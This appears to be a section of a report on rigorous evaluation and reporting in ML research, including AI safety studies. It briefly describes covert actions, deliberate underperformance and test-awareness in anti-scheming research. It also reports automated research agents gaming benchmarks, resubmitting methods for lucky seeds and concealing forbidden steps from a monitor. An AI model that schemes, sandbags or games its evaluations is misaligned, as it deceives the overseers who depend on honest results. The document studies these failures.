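*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, tested training methods meant to make models less sensitive to wording. It trained four models on tasks that each had several phrasings and scored them on held-out datasets. The baselines included training on one phrasing, several ways of mixing phrasings, and two published methods that penalize a model for treating different phrasings of a question differently.

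Averages can hide this sensitivity. Suppose one phrasing gets the first two of four questions right and another gets the last two right. Both phrasings score 50%, even though the wording determines whether each answer is right. Sadrieh measured how much the score on each question varied between phrasings. On average, 54% of this sensitivity came from particular combinations of phrasing and question, rather than from some phrasings being better or worse overall.

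Simply mixing phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation. One published method made answers more consistent on data like its training data, but not on the new datasets. Sadrieh's own methods nearly halved the variation, with little loss of accuracy, when training adjusted all of a model's weights. They compute updates separately for each phrasing and, where the updates would move a weight in opposite directions, keep only those in the stronger direction.

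Measuring variation across phrasings can mislead, because a model that always gets a question wrong is perfectly consistent on it. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variation over only the questions a model answers correctly with at least one phrasing. That set differs between models, so a method that newly solves a hard question with one phrasing out of ten adds a highly variable question to its own average and can look less robust. Comparing methods on a common set of questions would avoid this problem.

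In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions. These actions include secretly breaking instructions and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations designed to differ from the training situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

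The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In a hypothetical example, a model never acts covertly when it suspects a test and does so 20% of the time when it doesn't. If training raised the share of cases in which it suspects a test from 35% to 98%, its measured rate of covert actions would fall from 13% to 0.4%, but its behaviour outside tests would not change. Nothing suggests that awareness explains the whole improvement, but Apollo Research and OpenAI could not rule out that it explains part of it. More evaluations of the same kind would not settle the question if the model recognizes them too.

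### Automated search for safety methods

AI agents now search for safety training methods, so the number of attempts matters when judging any result. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then applied a larger search to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, made-up claims and privacy violations.

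For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and used them to plan the next attempt. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

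If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 91% afterwards, it achieved 85% of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. Shares of 80% and 20% have a geometric mean of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the geometric mean zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on one test. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

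The reported winner for each failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues say this biases its score upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had noise with a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high. The real bias is probably smaller, because later methods built on earlier ones and some were better than others.

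The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimizing but could not see the test questions. For each failure, one more benchmark was hidden from them. In all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the benchmarks they knew about also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. If the methods had no effect, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck, though its size may vary.

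The researchers used the hidden benchmark again to choose among the leading methods for the final tests, so it served as a validation set for those tests. The untouched test was Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In Petri, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

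In an additional experiment on two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents spent a week optimizing Petri scores directly instead of using Petri as a held-out test. The improvement in those scores is therefore not a held-out result.

Automatic monitoring covered 1,601 agent runs and excluded 2.4% of them for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, which amounts to selecting by random seed. Others wrote training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed a forbidden step. The monitor that checked each method's code was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share some of the agents' blind spots.

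The comparison with people is much less even. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. They could not see results and revise, while the agents could revise more than a hundred times. The best agent method beat the human ideas on all seven failures. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give people the same number of attempts, or score only the agents' first proposals. Comparing the agents' methods with the untrained model and the human ideas also doesn't show what a plain instruction in the prompt would have achieved.

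The search also depended on failures that existing benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is too hard to supervise this way, and that automated work on it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Hidden benchmarks can catch a method that fits only the visible ones, but not a mistake common to all of them, such as using language-model judges that reward answers that merely sound honest.

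## Reporting a gain so that others can check it

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu could not tell how much of the reported gain from random rewards was real, because they knew of no released copies of the trained models. Most people who check a published gain have a similar problem. The researchers who reported it knew how many settings they had tried, which seeds they had run and which questions each model got right, but they published only two average scores.

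### What a paper should state

Researchers already have most of the missing information in their own logs.

| What the paper states | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| Search space, number of trials and computing time for each method | Whether the baseline had a shorter or narrower search |
| The selection rule and the data it used | Whether the researchers chose models on test data, or with labels a user would not have |
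| When they first scored a model on the test set, and how often they did so afterwards | How far later decisions could have fitted the test set |
| The score for every seed | Whether the published run was typical or the best of several |
| Right or wrong for every test item | Whether the gain holds in a paired or clustered comparison |
| An interval for the difference between the methods | Whether chance could explain the gain |
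| The variants that failed | How many attempts the published method was chosen from |

Papers rarely state when the researchers first used the test set. A team can report its test score without qualification if it made every decision before scoring its model once, but not if it redesigned its method after seeing test scores, even if it chose the final settings on validation data.

Failed variants matter for a similar reason. Suppose a team tries five variants, none of them better than the baseline, and measures each gain with an independent error of 0.9 points. The best variant will appear to beat the baseline by about one point on average.

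Papers also need to identify the exact scoring program. Liao and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a score for machine translation that depends on settings papers often leave out. Changing those settings can move the score by up to 1.8 points, while the first and second systems on one translation leaderboard were 0.14 points apart.

The confidence interval should be for the difference between the two models, because separate intervals can mislead. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from a Canadian government department, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to prefer the second. That conclusion is right for 100 questions, because even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did,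 plus four more, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125.

With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the separate intervals still overlap slightly, at about 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%. But suppose the second model alone was right on 70 questions and the first alone on 30. The 95% interval for the difference is then about 2.1 to 5.9 points, which is good evidence that the second model is better.

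A paper should also say what its interval covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all questions like them. In Miller's example of 30 questions with ten answers each, the standard error was 5.8 points for generalized accuracy. It was 2.4 points for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and only the randomness of the answers counts. A researcher could therefore more than halve the interval by switching from generalized to benchmark accuracy without telling readers. NIST compared 22 language models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

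The same work recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. It usually gives narrower intervals than simple averages but depends on more assumptions. It also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, the table task had more consistent answers to each question but more variation between questions. Adding questions would therefore help make the table score more precise, while collecting repeated answers would help more on the fallacy task.

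Publishing every answer can spoil a test, because later models may train on it. ISED suggests keeping a large proportion of test data private for this reason. Researchers can still publish enough for others to check a paired comparison without revealing any questions. The comparison needs only an item number and a mark of right or wrong for each model, plus a group number if the standard error is clustered.

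### What checklists and official guidance require

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items for research that uses machine learning to support a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on the items. They built partly on an earlier checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but criticized it for omitting the question of which population a claim is about. That question is central to robustness, since a method that works on cartoons may fail on hospital scans.

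However, Kapoor and colleagues exclude typical NeurIPS papers from their checklist because those papers propose methods and don't answer scientific questions. Most of the robustness papers discussed so far are of that kind. Kapoor and colleagues add that parts of the checklist could still be useful for such papers, and they let authors and referees decide which items apply.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most detailed official guidance for language models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside organizations that test models with existing benchmarks.

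| | Kapoor and colleagues | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Details for the reported models | Every setting tried, and the reason for the final choice | Settings of the tested model |
| Baseline | A justification for the choice | Human or AI baselines, where they suit the purpose | Not mentioned |
| Separate test data | A justification that modelling used only training data | Separate sets for tuning and scoring | Some test data kept private |
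| Uncertainty | Intervals or standard deviations | Standard errors or intervals | Intervals for almost all evaluations |
| Results for each item | Code and a script to regenerate the results | Full logs, kept on file | Not mentioned |
| Failed variants | A description of all models trained | A record of discarded settings | Not mentioned |

A referee could use the REFORMS item on baselines to ask for equal tuning. But no entry in the table requires a paper to report the number of tuning trials for each method or an interval for the difference, so a paper could satisfy all three documents and still compare a method tuned over 50 trials with a baseline tuned over five.

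The Network advises evaluators to explore with two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the benchmark, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. It calls tuning on the scored data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It also asks evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, which would show when they first used the test items.

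On small benchmarks, the split makes scores much less precise. Splitting a 500-question test would leave 100 to 150 questions for scoring, which would raise the standard error at 50% accuracy from 2.2 points to between 4.1 and 5.0. Splitting the 30-question AIME would leave six to nine, too few for any useful comparison. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. For the AIME, an evaluator could tune on an earlier year's questions and score on the whole of the latest test.

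The Network leaves out red-team tests, in which evaluators try to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Many safety results come from these two kinds of test. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, although it expects many of the same practices to apply. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a similar voluntary draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results.

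### Registered reports

For a registered report, a journal reviews the researchers' plan and agrees, before the results are known, to publish them. A plan for a robustness study could fix the baseline, both search spaces, the number of trials, the selection rule and the analysis. The researchers would then have no reason to tune the baseline poorly, since the journal would publish the results even if they showed no gain.

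*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* lists registered reports among the reforms proposed for psychology and other fields, which shows interest in the idea but not that it works. Registered reports are hard to use in machine learning because people invent methods through many unplanned experiments, which they can't register in advance. A team could develop its method freely and register only the final comparison, on test data it has never used. Akhtar and colleagues followed the same order in their study of Muon.

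Preregistration is a lighter version that needs no journal. The Network describes evaluators who write and approve their experiments and a draft of the results report before they start work on the model. This stops them from changing the analysis after seeing the scores, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish a disappointing result.

### Whether the rules change what researchers publish

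Kapoor and colleagues cite a study which found that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. The share rose above 75% after the conference introduced its checklist in 2019, even though the checklist only recommended including them.

The rise may not be entirely due to the checklist. Sharing code was becoming more common anyway, and there was no control group of conferences without a checklist. More importantly, shared code lets readers rerun a comparison but doesn't make it fair. If the baseline had one trial and the new method had 50, rerunning the code will reproduce the inflated gain.

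Researchers who promise to share their data later often don't. Kapoor and colleagues describe a study that requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share them on request, and failed to get the data for 93% of the papers. In another, researchers requested materials from the authors behind 204 papers in the journal *Science*, and only 44% responded. Conferences and journals will therefore get more trial records and item results by requiring them at submission than by accepting promises to share them later.

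The editors of a special issue on predicting children's life outcomes spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of its 12 papers, but succeeded with only seven. Installing the right version of each software package was often hard. The editors published the other five papers with whatever code and data they had.

There is less evidence on tuning and baselines, and it is discouraging. Liao and colleagues found the same failures in many fields. In recommender systems, an old method called matrix factorization beat all the newer ones when it was well tuned. In information retrieval, a method from 2004 was better than every neural network published up to 2019. They note that these mistakes are simple and well known, and conclude that machine learning has no working mechanism to prevent them because they keep recurring. Their review dates from 2021, only two years after the NeurIPS checklist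 appeared, so it can't show whether later checklists have helped.

Liao and colleagues also found that, in a random sample of 103 papers from four major conferences, more than 65% used three datasets or fewer to test their methods. Readers of such papers have little evidence that a gain will carry over to new data, however carefully the authors report it.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* suggests that poor reporting standards help to explain leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training, and points out that existing checklists and model descriptions don't address it. REFORMS has three items on leakage, one of which covers near-duplicate examples and patients who appear in both the training and the test data. Even in CIFAR-100, a well-known benchmark, about 10% of the test images have duplicates in the training set, and according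 to Liao and colleagues, removing them lowered accuracy by as much as 14% in relative terms.

### System cards from September 2026

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. Developers write these cards about their own products and choose what to include, so readers have to check the claims for themselves.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected the card's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal this kind of error, because repeated runs with the same wrong setting give similar scores and therefore a narrow interval around a wrong score. Outsiders can find such an error if the card gives the full configuration. OpenAI also provides a dated list of corrections, so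 people who have already quoted the old figure can learn that it has changed.

On the same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of the card's alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Those results matter for later comparisons because the difference between Astra's score on an old version and a newer model's score on the new one would reflect changes in both the model and the test.

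OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems. A small number of verified successes would support a claim that a model can do something. OpenAI also states that it significantly strengthened its protections in response. This second claim is a comparison, so it needs more evidence: how often harmful actions succeeded with the old and new protections, how many attempts each rate covers, and whether OpenAI had used the same attempts to design the protections.

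Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states in its summary that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all cyber evaluations we report". The sentence names the baseline but not the size of the lead, the number of trials or an interval, so a reader has to look for those under each evaluation. Even the number of evaluations would help readers judge whether the result could be due to chance. If two models were equally good and the tests were independent, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur in about 2% of comparisons on ten tests, but one at least as uneven as four to one would occur in 37.5% of comparisons on five.

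A system card can report complete statistics and still leave some doubts unresolved. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but finds some of its verdicts more confident than the methods justify. The evaluators were mostly from the same model family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An interval calculated from their judgements would not account for any error those assumptions caused.

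### A worked audit

In an invented example, a paper reports that a new training method raises accuracy at an unseen hospital by 4.0 points. The researchers tried many more settings for their own method than for the baseline, and chose both models by their scores at the unseen hospital. An auditor repeats the comparison, making one correction at a time.

| Step | Gain |
|---|---|
| As published | 4.0 points |
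| Baseline given the same number of trials | 2.4 points |
| Both models chosen on held-out validation data as well | 1.5 points |
| 95% interval, with a standard error of 0.9 | −0.3 to 3.3 points |

The auditor can conclude that the published figure of 4.0 is too high, because less than half of the gain remains and 4.0 is outside the interval. Chance could explain the remaining gain, since the interval includes zero and the p-value is about 0.10.

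The method may still work, since a true gain of three points fits the data about as well as a gain of zero does. The division of the inflation into 1.6 points from unequal tuning and 0.9 from selection on test data depends on the order of the corrections, because a longer search also gives researchers more chances to pick a model that was lucky on the test set. The audit gives no reason to accuse anyone of dishonesty, since copying a baseline's old settings and keeping the best checkpoint are common habits.

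Whether to run more experiments depends on where the standard error comes from. Suppose the auditor trained each method with five seeds. Variation between training runs contributes 0.8 points to the standard error and the limited number of patients contributes 0.4, which combine to √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.9.

- **More patients from the same hospital.** Even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.8. If the gain stayed at 1.5, the interval would still just include zero.
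- **Ten more seeds for each method.** This takes 20 training runs and reduces the standard error to about 0.6. If the gain stayed at 1.5, the interval would run from 0.3 to 2.7.
- **A longer search for both methods.** Fifty more trials each would take 100 training runs and would not make the existing comparison more precise. It makes sense only if one method's best setting was at the edge of its range.

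Of the three options, the extra seeds are the most useful for the resources they take, but they may not be enough to show whether the gain is real. If the true gain is 1.5 points, 15 seeds per method have about a 70% chance of giving an interval that excludes zero, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 25. The auditor should choose the number of seeds in advance, because someone who tests after five seeds and again after 15, and claims a gain if either result is significant, will do so about 8% of the time when there is no gain, rather than 5%.

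The intervals above all concern patients at one hospital, while the paper's claim is presumably about new hospitals in general. Before training anything, the auditor should therefore look for labelled scans from a second unseen hospital. Scoring the ten existing networks on them takes very little compute.

Some readers can decide without another run, such as a hospital that would adopt the method only for a gain of at least four points.

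### Who can afford to report everything

Researchers at small laboratories object that strict reporting rules favour rich ones. A company can train 25 networks per method and search at length for the best settings for every baseline, while a doctoral student may only have enough compute for three runs. If referees treat more runs as better science, they will accept the company's mediocre idea over the student's good one.

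The objection applies to only part of the list at the start of this section. Equal searches and repeated training take computing power, but reporting the number of trials, the selection rule, the date of the first test, the scores for each seed and the failed variants takes only a few pages and some careful record-keeping. Reporting these items can also replace some of the computation. If the paper in the invented audit had included the score of every trial, a reader could have used the expected-best curve to estimate the method's result with fewer trials. That would have given a rough version of the first correction without training a network.

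Even so, checks that need few resources miss many errors. A list of trials doesn't show whether the baseline's search range left out its good settings, and item results don't show whether a model saw the test questions in training. Someone has to run the experiment again to find such errors. The International Network tells evaluators to start with small runs, but it leaves open which practices those with few resources should put first and whether less demanding versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

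Researchers with little computing power should probably prioritize reporting the number of trials for each method and the result on every test item. Several gains in earlier sections shrank or disappeared once the baseline was tuned as hard as the new method. Results for each item make a comparison more precise without extra computation.

Honest reporting can also get a paper rejected from a conference. An author who lists 12 failed variants looks less convincing than a rival who tried just as many and mentions none. Fregonara and colleagues propose that researchers openly admit tuning on test data, but those who volunteered this would be at the same disadvantage. Conferences would therefore have to ask every author for the same information.

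Public bodies could also take on some of this work. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme, announced in July 2026, that scores models on datasets their developers can't see. Researchers can contribute a dataset and have NIST test leading models on it, and developers can submit their own models. A small laboratory could get a held-out score this way without building a private test set. The programme scores finished models, though, so it can't show whether the gain came from the new method or from a longer search. To determine that, a reader would still need the authors' record of their trials.
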